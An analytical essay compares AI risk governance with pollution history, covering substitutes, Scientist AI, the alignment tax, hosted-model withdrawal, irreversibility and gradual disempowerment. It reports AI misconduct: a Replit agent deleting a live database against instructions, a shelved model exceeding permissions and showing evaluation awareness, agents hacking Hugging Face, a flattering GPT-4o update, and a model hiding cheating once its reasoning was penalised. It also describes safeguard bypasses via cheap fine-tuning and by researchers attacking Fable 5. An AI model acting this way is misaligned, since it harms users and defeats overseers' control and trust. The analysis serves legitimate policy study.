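Companies can also win public support by sharing their gains. The oil and gas industry keeps strong support in the places where it produces, and where it pays high wages, royalties to landowners and taxes that fund schools. Resources advises AI companies to offer comparable local benefits. It also recommends that the federal government tax AI profits and invest some of the money in a permanent fund, an idea both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed. This would be fairer than leaving all the gains with shareholders, but it could also make AI harder to restrain by giving voters a personal interest in its profits, as Alaska's oil fund does with oil wealth by sending nearly every resident a yearly cheque.

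### When societies have given up a technology

According to a forum essay on AI takeoff speeds, when people voluntarily stopped using a technology in the past, its harm was usually visible or they lost little by giving it up. DDT was killing birds that Americans cared about. Chemical weapons work badly against an army that has prepared for them. Airships were already losing to aeroplanes before the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up all their nuclear weapons, but the major nuclear powers have all kept enough weapons to deter an attack. The essay concludes that a society increasingly dependent on AI is unlikely to halt it.

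The list is short and one person chose the cases, so it can't establish a law. The essay mentions an exception, the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to limit genetic engineering before it had hurt anyone. But they soon relaxed those limits, and most of the research went ahead. The pattern seems sound as a rough guide, and it suggests that limits on AI capability will be hard to achieve, because such limits would mean a large loss and the worst harm might not be visible beforehand.

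A researcher at Apollo Research doubts that a serious accident would make AI easier to restrain. In the discussion under *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a post about how AI development could go wrong, he says he expects that by the time AI causes severe loss of life, the deaths will look small beside the benefits, so nobody will see a reason to pause. If each death is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths come to $500 million, less than 0.5% of what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn in a year. Similarly, no country has given up cars, even though road crashes kill more than a million people a year.

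A commenter replied that dozens of deaths in a single incident would be enough to alarm the public. People react more strongly to deaths that happen at once than to the same number spread over a year, which is partly why nuclear accidents frighten them more than coal smoke. Alarm would also be reasonable, because fifty deaths from a system that had escaped its developer's control would be evidence that a much larger disaster was possible. The $500 million figure doesn't account for that.

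Countries disagreed about nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Italy, which got only a few per cent of its electricity from reactors, voted against nuclear power within 19 months and soon shut its plants. West Germany got about 30%, and Germany closed its last reactors only in 2023. France got about 70% and kept building. National politics explains some of this, but the countries that depended least on reactors gave them up soonest. If AI follows the same pattern, an accident in the next few years is more likely to bring lasting limits than the same accident after hospitals and banks can no longer work without it.

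## Is there a safer substitute for more capable AI?

People give up a hazard more readily when something else can do its job. Italy could close its reactors soon after Chernobyl because Italians could get electricity elsewhere, some of it from reactors in France. The usual worry with AI is that there is no substitute for more capable systems.

A substitute has to give users nearly the same service, lack the danger that made people want to replace the original, and be cheap enough to spread widely. The oldest substitute for an AI system is a person, who can provide nearly the same service for most present uses and can't copy himself onto computers, but usually costs far more.

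Unlike a substitute, a filter leaves the hazardous process running and catches the harm on the way out. A scrubber on a coal plant removes sulphur dioxide from the smoke, but the plant still burns coal, and the pollution returns as soon as the scrubber breaks. Suppose an AI system attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year and a filter stops 99% of them, so ten get through. If companies use the system ten times as much, a hundred get through, and if someone steals the system and removes the filter, they all do. A small failure rate is tolerable when the harm is spam, but not when it is an attack that could kill millions.

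### What replaced CFCs

CFCs had many uses, and no single chemical replaced them in all of them.

| Use of CFCs | Main replacements | What users gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Propane and butane, pump sprays | Little, though the new gases burn |
| Fridges and car air conditioning | HFC-134a, a gas without chlorine | Old equipment, which needed different lubricants |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Water, citrus-based solvents, or soldering that needs no cleaning | Familiar factory methods |
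| Asthma inhalers | HFC gases, dry powders | Cheap inhalers, for some years |

CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in refrigeration. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to gases that cost less. Accounts differ on how hard it was to replace CFCs in refrigeration. GESDA describes the substitutes as "close at hand". *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) reports that DuPont, the largest producer, spent years calling alternatives technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

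Both accounts are partly right. Chemists already knew of HFC-134a, but nobody had made it in bulk, tested it thoroughly for toxicity or built fridges for it. DuPont looked for replacements in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when it no longer expected a law that would create a market for them. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling.

The treaty allowed for this uncertainty by requiring cuts before a full set of substitutes existed, without demanding a total ban. Industrialised countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out only in 1990, once replacements looked practical, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries got ten extra years and help from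 a fund, which GESDA says had reached $4 billion by 2019. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined.

DuPont also had a commercial reason to change sides. It made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and faced growing competition from producers in countries such as India and Mexico. Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, argued in an interview with GESDA that a ban suited the market leaders because they could switch to substitutes faster than their rivals. An AI company might support a strict safety law for the same reason, but only if it had a safer design that its competitors lacked.

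Regulation does not always produce a substitute. The makers of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in cookware, textiles and aircraft, have not found replacements for many uses. Ans Kolk, another of GESDA's interviewees, had hoped the largest producers would do what the CFC producers did, but she finds the chemistry more complicated and the incentives weaker. A company's claim that no alternative exists deserves suspicion, but it is sometimes true.

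HFCs were a partial solution. They contain no chlorine, so they don't destroy ozone, but they trap heat. A tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. The CFC it usually replaced was several times worse, so the switch still helped the climate, but HFC emissions rose with the fast-growing demand for cooling. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFC use by more than 80% over the following decades. A substitute can remove one danger and still pose another. Anyone who proposes a safer kind of AI should therefore say which danger it removes, since fraud, weapons design and loss of control are different problems.

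### Systems built for one task

Narrow AI is the most familiar candidate. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, and it has given biologists predictions for more than 200 million. It can't write a phishing email or plan a cyberattack. For a biologist who needs a protein structure, it is better than a chatbot and passes all three tests.

Specialised systems are harder to substitute for general ones outside tasks like predicting protein structures. Much of the value of a general system comes from jobs that nobody anticipated, or that combine several skills, such as reading a contract, checking it against a spreadsheet and drafting a reply. A company could buy a separate tool for each step, but developers would have to find data for each tool, and someone would have to connect them. Specialised systems don't always perform better in their own field either. In 2023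 Bloomberg introduced a language model trained largely on financial documents. Within months, researchers found that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 beat it on several financial tests.

Narrow systems probably remove most of the risk of losing control, because a program such as a protein predictor has no information about its operators or how to deceive them. But people can still misuse them. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described changing a drug-discovery program to favour toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of these molecules, and synthesis is a serious obstacle, but the program's narrowness didn't prevent it from being used to design poisons.

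A common way to make narrow systems is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. If a company has to build a powerful general system first, its customers may get a safe product while the hazard stays in the company's own data centre.

### A general system without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, Cohen and colleagues argue that humans can lose control of an AI system only if it has intelligence, "affordances" (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that removing any one of these would prevent most of the danger. Narrow AI restricts intelligence, whereas their proposed "Scientist AI" keeps general intelligence but has no goals of its own, and its only action is to state how probable something is.

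The design has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories that explain the data, and an "inference machine" uses them to answer questions. The weight of each theory depends on how well it fits and how simple it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−L)

Here L is the length of the theory in bits, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The inference machine answers a question by averaging the predictions of all plausible theories. Suppose two theories are equally simple and explain the evidence about a new drug equally well. One predicts that the drug will harm 40% of patients, and the other predicts no harm. The machine should answer 20%, whereas a system that had settled on the second theory would call the drug safe.

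This would be useful to scientists. The machine could compare hypotheses and suggest the experiment likely to reduce uncertainty most, and people would carry it out. It would be much less useful to customers who want work done. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the idea, gives the example of asking whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and getting a probability of 0.05. A firm that wants software written or invoices chased needs more than a probability, and AI companies increasingly sell agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

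Users could add the missing part by writing a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, carries out that action and feeds back the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this loop would turn it into an agent, and that someone could also ask it for help with a bioweapon. They propose technical safeguards, security and law as remedies. I think the design creates a trade-off, because the Scientist AI fails the service test for much paid work unless users add the loop, which may make it fail the hazard test.

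The cost is unknown. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems.

### What the 2026 proof covers

The main result since then is mathematical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that deceives people. LawZero announced the result in July as *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

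The argument relies on two features of the training. First, developers would label the data so that the new predictor learns from records such as "this author wrote X" and treats the truth of X as a separate question. Ordinary language models instead learn to continue human writing, including lies and pleas for survival. Second, training would never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. His forecast is accurate because he can make it come true and has a reason to do so.

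The central theorem puts a limit on the chance of a bad result:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Developers can group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured the real values. Bengio's team expects R to be tiny because a disaster would require many false reassurances that fit together, and a randomly chosen predictor would hardly ever produce them. The team also expects C to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences.

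This is a serious argument, but its conclusion depends on how accurate its estimates of C and R are. It also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attacks through cleverly written questions, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. There is no finished algorithm for labeling the data, only a list of requirements. LawZero itself says the assumptions would benefit from "empirical stress-testing".

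Scientist AI may be usable as a filter before it can serve as a substitute. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm. That risk is far too high, so the system withholds the prediction. The same method could check the actions of an ordinary agent, such as one that proposes a software patch, an example given in *AI Safety* (2026). *AI Safety* treats the predictor as one safeguard alongside independent verification and operational controls.

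A checker leaves the agent itself as hazardous as before. According to the 2025 paper, the checker must also be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might outwit it. Somebody, perhaps a government, would therefore have to pay for a second leading system used mainly to block the agent's actions. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which a publicly supported project that put safety ahead of speed could improve matters. The model doesn't show that such a project would succeed technically.

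### Training a general system to behave

Most developers are counting on alignment training, which tries to make a general system do what its developers and users intend. People or other models rate the system's answers, and further training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Alignment training easily passes the service test because customers keep the general system. It also passes the cost test, as the evidence below shows.

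Alignment training does less well on the hazard test. Unlike a separate program that filters answers, it changes the model itself, but it often leaves the dangerous knowledge in place and teaches the model not to use it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. A product that could be turned back into the original this cheaply would not count as a substitute.

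Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training comes closer to a safer substitute. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data, and they resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, and much larger models might infer some of what was removed. The method also would not help much against loss of control, because a model can deceive its operators without knowing any biology.

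### How much does alignment cost?

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, money or time that developers give up for safety. A careful company can keep up with less careful rivals if this tax is low, but falls behind if it is high.

The alignment tax has been low for ordinary good behaviour. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training data. On balance, customers got a better product.

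Filters on AI models have come to need less computing power and refuse fewer ordinary requests. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers, had cut the success rate of a set of attacks on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of real users' requests. A year later the company reported a version that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing power.

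The results are less reassuring for models that reason at length before answering. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one such model to refuse harmful requests and found that its accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 31%. A gentler method reduced accuracy by only about 7%, but the model then complied with harmful requests much more often than it did under the first method. The study used one fairly small model and simple training, so large companies can probably do better.

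All these figures measure the tax for preventing misuse or rudeness. Nobody knows the tax for a system that people could trust not to seize control, because nobody knows how to build one. Part of that tax may come from forgoing some kinds of training. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. They advised developers not to penalise the reasoning, so that people could keep monitoring it, even if this meant a somewhat worse model.

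### Will customers pay for safety?

In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, Newman doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. The doubt is understandable, because an unsafe developer can copy any useful feature of a safe system and skip the precautions.

The natural reply is that customers want reliability and obedience. InstructGPT supports this, and so do accidents like the one in July 2025, when Replit's AI coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to make no changes. A developer whose agents never did this could charge more.

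The reply works for harm that falls on the customer. Suppose an unsafe agent does $1,000 of work a month and causes its owner $30 of damage, while a safe one at the same price does $950 of work and causes no damage. The owner gains $970 from the unsafe agent and $950 from the safe one, so he buys the unsafe one. If the unsafe agent also does $300 of damage to strangers, society would be better off with the safe one, but the owner has no reason to switch unless a court makes him pay for all of that damage, which would reduce his gain from the unsafe agent to $670.

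Customers can also prefer AI that behaves worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and admitted that it had relied too much on their short-term approval. Catastrophic risk is even harder for a market to price, because a company that caused the worst outcome would not survive to pay damages. Newman therefore seems right about the most important dangers, though he understates how willing customers are to pay for ordinary safety.

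He also suggests that a technical advance can get around the problem by making a law possible. If developers had a robust way to watermark AI-generated content, for example, governments could require everyone to use it. Safe systems would then only have to be good enough for voters and companies to tolerate the law. They would not have to beat unsafe systems on price, just as HFC-134a did not have to beat CFCs on price once CFCs were illegal.

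### A cheaper model in place of a shelved one

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship, and released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. This was a small test of whether having an alternative makes restraint easier. According to Reuters, Astra sometimes did things in internal tests that it had no permission to do.

Having Sol probably helped, because OpenAI could offer customers something new and those customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which the company had begun to release earlier that month. OpenAI gave up an improvement, but nobody lost a service they already had. That is a much smaller sacrifice than withdrawing a system that hospitals or banks depend on.

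The episode is still weak evidence. OpenAI was already under heavy pressure after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and it might have shelved Astra even without a substitute to sell. A model that would not stay within its limits was also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it as well as concern for the public. And Sol was a less powerful model from the same family, so it is closer to petrol with less lead than to unleaded petrol.

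OpenAI's restraint was also brief. By November thezvi was discussing GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model. If OpenAI had fixed the fault by then, the precaution delayed it by only a month or two. But the successor's evaluation awareness makes it harder to tell from tests whether the fault was gone. It would be stronger evidence of restraint if a company held back a model while a rival was selling an equally capable one.

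## Could the world recover from a mistake?

If OpenAI shelves a model, it can still release it later, but a release can be much harder to undo. Many people who worry about AI consider this the most important difference from pollution. The world damaged the ozone layer, noticed, and began to repair it, whereas a bad enough mistake with AI might leave nobody able to repair the damage.

Recovery means returning towards the earlier condition after people cut the source of harm. The speed of recovery varies enormously between pollutants, and victims don't always recover when the environment does.

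### How fast a pollutant disappears

In the stock equation, dS/dt = E − δS, setting emissions (E) to zero leaves only decay. The stock after t years is then

S(t) = S₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

where S₀ is the stock when emissions stop and h is the half-life, the time in which half of any given amount disappears. (The half-life is ln 2 divided by the decay rate δ, so a half-life of 50 years means that about 1.4% of the stock disappears each year.) With a 50-year half-life, half the pollutant remains after 50 years, a quarter after 100 and an eighth after 150.

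Carbon dioxide follows almost the same path at first but later diverges from it. The last column below uses a formula that Fortunat Joos and colleagues fitted in 2013 to the average of several carbon-cycle models.

| Years after emission | Left of a pollutant with a 50-year half-life | Left of the carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 25% | 41% |
| 200 | 6% | 35% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.001% | 24% |

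After the quick early uptake, the deep ocean absorbs more carbon dioxide over centuries, and slow reactions with sediments and rock remove the rest. The warming lasts even longer than these figures suggest. In 2009 Susan Solomon and three colleagues calculated that temperatures would hardly fall for a thousand years after emissions stopped, because the ocean would also take up less heat, roughly offsetting the cooling from the decline in carbon dioxide.

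People could speed up the recovery by using machines to capture carbon dioxide from the air. But lowering the concentration by one part per million means removing about 7.8 billion tonnes, which would cost $780 billion even at $100 a tonne, far below today's prices. Carbon dioxide is therefore already one pollutant from which the world practically cannot recover within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

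### Ozone and lead

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. If current policies stay in place, it should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Recovery takes this long because CFCs drift around the lower atmosphere for decades before they rise high enough for sunlight to break them apart, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared.

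The ozone hole can be large in a given year even while the ozone layer is recovering. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to unusually strong polar winds that trapped cold air over a larger area. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

The treaty also left a gap by exempting ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, about 3.6% now escapes, and the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years, to about 2073. (Without the leaks, the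 study's date would be 2066. The 2022 assessment gave 2040, so the two seem to measure recovery differently.) Scientists found the leaks only because some of them were still checking nearly forty years after the treaty.

Lead left American children's blood much faster. The half-life of lead in blood is about a month, although bones hold it for decades and roadside soil for even longer. Average blood lead in the United States fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in petrol. The typical level in children aged one to five fell 95%, from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 0.7 in 2017–2018.

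The children who had already absorbed the lead did not recover in the same way. In a trial published in 2001, Walter Rogan and colleagues gave 780 children with high blood lead either a drug that removes the metal or a placebo. The drug lowered blood lead, but three years later the children who took it did no better on tests of intelligence or behaviour than those given the placebo. The reduction was modest, so a larger one might have helped, but nobody has found a treatment that reverses the damage. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 170 million living Americans had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as small children. Some of the harm from ozone loss is also permanent, because people have died of skin cancer.

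Pollution mistakes were never fully reversible, but governments could stop the damage from spreading to more people. For lead and CFCs, they could do this within a generation or two.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

By this standard, AI sometimes looks much better than pollution. Most leading American models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer owns or rents, and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can therefore cut off every customer at once.

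Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a few partners could use. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, dates the announcement to the same day. A model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people became unavailable within hours. By contrast, about two-thirds of the CFC-12 that leaked from fridges in 1985 is still in the air.

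The company also had time to fix the problem. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to the model the next day.

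Still, the episode was an easy test. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone depended on it, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. Withdrawing the model also stopped only new use. Anyone who had already used it to find a flaw in a bank's software would still have known about the flaw.

The suspension also did not remove the ability that had prompted it. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but if it is right, anyone who wanted this help could have got it elsewhere throughout those weeks. The government seems not to have wanted to rely on withdrawal alone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to offer its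 latest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners.

### What could make an AI mistake permanent

An AI mistake might be irreversible because people have copied a model's weights, because nobody can withdraw the knowledge of how to build it, because institutions have come to depend on AI, or because humanity has died out or lost control for good. The evidence is strongest for copied weights and weakens roughly in the order listed.

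A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but it could not get the copies back. Many companies, including Moonshot, now publish weights on purpose. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, it could not have complied with the government's order three days later.

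The copies are permanent, but they may become less dangerous. The leaked LLaMA models are weak by today's standards, and a model that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to attackers as programmers fix those flaws. The danger from a copied model therefore has something like a half-life, which depends on how fast defences improve. It would be long for a model that could help design a pathogen, because nobody can quickly update the human immune system.

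Knowledge is harder to contain than a file. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, helped by spies and by knowing that such a bomb could work. But people sometimes lose the ability to make things. When the United States refurbished its W76 nuclear warheads in the 2000s, it found it no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and almost all the staff who had made it were gone. Recovering the process took years and tens of millions of dollars. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons might in this sense be "uninvented" if nobody built them for long enough.

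Something similar could happen to AI, though probably not soon. Google researchers published the basic design behind today's language models in 2017, and thousands of engineers know the practical tricks. But training a leading model also takes an enormous number of advanced chips, so the ability to use this knowledge could be withdrawn even if the knowledge itself can't be. Future AI systems might supply the practical skill that people tend to lose, or need far fewer chips, but this is conjecture.

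Evidence on dependence comes mainly from studies of individual workers. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28% before the clinics introduced AI to 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of this, since the study did not assign doctors at random. The study also did not test whether doctors would regain the skill if the clinics removed the AI, though they probably would with practice. Dependence of this kind takes years to reverse, which is a serious problem for a hospital in an emergency. It becomes permanent only if nobody remains who can teach the skill, or if institutions no longer have any reason to bring people back.

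Extinction is irreversible by definition, so evidence can only help us estimate how likely it is. No AI system has come close to causing it. The Hugging Face hack showed that people can lose control of an AI system temporarily. For the loss to be permanent, a system would also have to secure its own computers and electricity, resist every attempt to stop it, and keep doing both indefinitely. Some people have argued that a very capable system might manage this, but nobody has observed it.

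### How people could lose the means to correct course

Every recovery from pollution depended on someone with the power to order it. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere did not reduce parliaments' power to act. A polluting industry can weaken the response to its own pollution, as oil and lead companies did by spending their profits on delaying regulation, but voters and courts kept enough power to overrule those companies eventually.

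Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove that power without any system rebelling or any sudden jump in capability. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
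3. As AI takes over the work and the decisions, the systems need people less, so both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Losing influence in one system makes it harder to keep in the others, since money buys political power and political power makes money.
6. People could therefore end up unable to direct resources or events, and perhaps unable to secure food and shelter, with no means of regaining control.

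Governments and businesses respond to people partly because they need them. In August 1980, strikers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union. If the shipyards had run without workers, the government would have had little reason to negotiate. Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and businesses have less reason to care what former workers want to buy.

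Competition could remove people from decisions without anyone intending it. A company that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds, and armies and government offices face the same pressure. Early experience may also be reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. People judging by their pay would see no problem until they had almost no bargaining power left.

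Some remedies also weaken people's position. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and sends every citizen an income. The citizens can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people live well but control very little, from one in which AI-run businesses price them out of land and energy. Even the milder outcome could be permanent, because people would have no leverage left with which to regain control.

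"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests remedies that include measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of some of them, and building AI delegates that represent individual people. It concedes that the more valuable the work such rules forbid, the harder firms will try to get around them, and it says nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping people from gradually losing influence to AI.

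### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the harm would not be enough to stop it when the firms that profit can use their money to influence both laws and public opinion. For similar reasons, they doubt that governments, markets and culture would keep each other in check. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence governments and to make smoking attractive. Smoking has since fallen steeply in most rich countries, which suggests that societies can recover from such influence. But voters remained no less necessary to the economy during that time, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would make them less necessary.

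Another objection is that firms won't hand over control in the first place. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that badly supervised AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that supervising it will become a growing part of people's jobs. Their argument fits present systems well, but would be weaker if AI became reliable enough that supervisors mostly slowed it down. The two sides disagree about whether and how soon that will happen.

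People might also keep their influence by owning the AI companies instead of working for them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners held most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to factory owners. The example is a fair warning about relative decline, but it does little to show that owners would become destitute, because the landowners lost to other people and many stayed rich for generations. A more immediate problem is that most people own very few shares.

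The best historical evidence for the argument comes from "rentier states", governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and seem to answer less to their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how strong the effect is. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, once governments rather than foreign companies were collecting most of the profit. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI revenue works the same way, established democracies may resist the change better than the argument implies. However, oil states still need human police and soldiers, so we can't infer from them what would happen to a government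 that needed neither.

AI itself might also help. If every system did what its user wanted, people could ask their systems to explain a new law, warn them when their influence was shrinking, and organise others who felt the same. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such delegates could be useful, but say that aligning each system with its user is not enough. A company's AI could faithfully serve the company while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want, just as honest employees can work for a firm that pollutes a river.

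The argument gives good reason to think that mistakes with AI could become harder to correct as they accumulate. It gives less reason to think the loss would be permanent, because a permanent loss would require every remaining source of influence to fail at about the same time and never recover. If the argument is right, people also have more influence now than they will have later, so even someone who thinks the worst outcome is unlikely has a reason to use it early.

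### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why a step that can't be undone needs a stronger case than one that can. Suppose officials are deciding whether to develop a wild valley. If they wait, they can still develop it next year. If they develop it now and then learn that the valley was more valuable wild, they can't restore it. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, usually called option value, as long as people will learn something in the meantime. This holds even if the officials are not averse to risk.

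The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. In this invented example, a company thinks a new model is 90% likely to be safe and 10% likely to be dangerous, and expects to find out which within a year. The figures are benefits to society in billions of dollars.

| Choice | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | −80 | 1 |
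| Wait a year, then decide | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Host the model now and withdraw it if necessary | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |

Publishing the weights now looks worthwhile by itself, since its expected value is positive. But waiting is worth $7.1 billion more, even though it costs $1 billion if the model turns out to be safe. Nearly all of this gain comes from learning. If the company learned nothing over the next year, waiting and then publishing would be worth only $0.1 billion, less than publishing now.

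Hosting does slightly better than waiting in this example, because customers get the benefit immediately and the company can still withdraw the model. The Fable 5 suspension shows that this is possible. The low figure of −5 depends on the company noticing the danger early, nobody stealing the weights, and customers not relying on the model so heavily that nobody dares switch it off. If any of these conditions fails, the loss moves towards the −80 of published weights, and waiting becomes the better choice.

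Delay is the worse choice when the benefit lost by waiting is greater than the value of the information gained. In the example, waiting is better than immediate publication unless the delay destroys almost nine-tenths of the model's benefit. A loss that large would be unusual for an office assistant but possible for a tool that helps contain an epidemic already under way. Waiting is also pointless if the important lessons come only from real use. Developers would then learn more from a small hosted release than from a year of thinking. Waiting achieves little if somebody else is about to publish an equally dangerous model, because the irreversible step will happen anyway.

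Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a more capable AI would lead to medicines that save 100,000 American lives a year, a year's delay would cause deaths that can't be undone. Suppose the disaster would kill all 340 million Americans alive now. Counting only those people, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 3,400. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. Nobody can measure changes in risk that finely, but the comparison shows that a delay has to lower the risk to be justified. A year's delay might well lower it enough if researchers learned how to detect a deceptive model in that time. If they learned nothing, the delay would mostly postpone the risk, along with the medicines.

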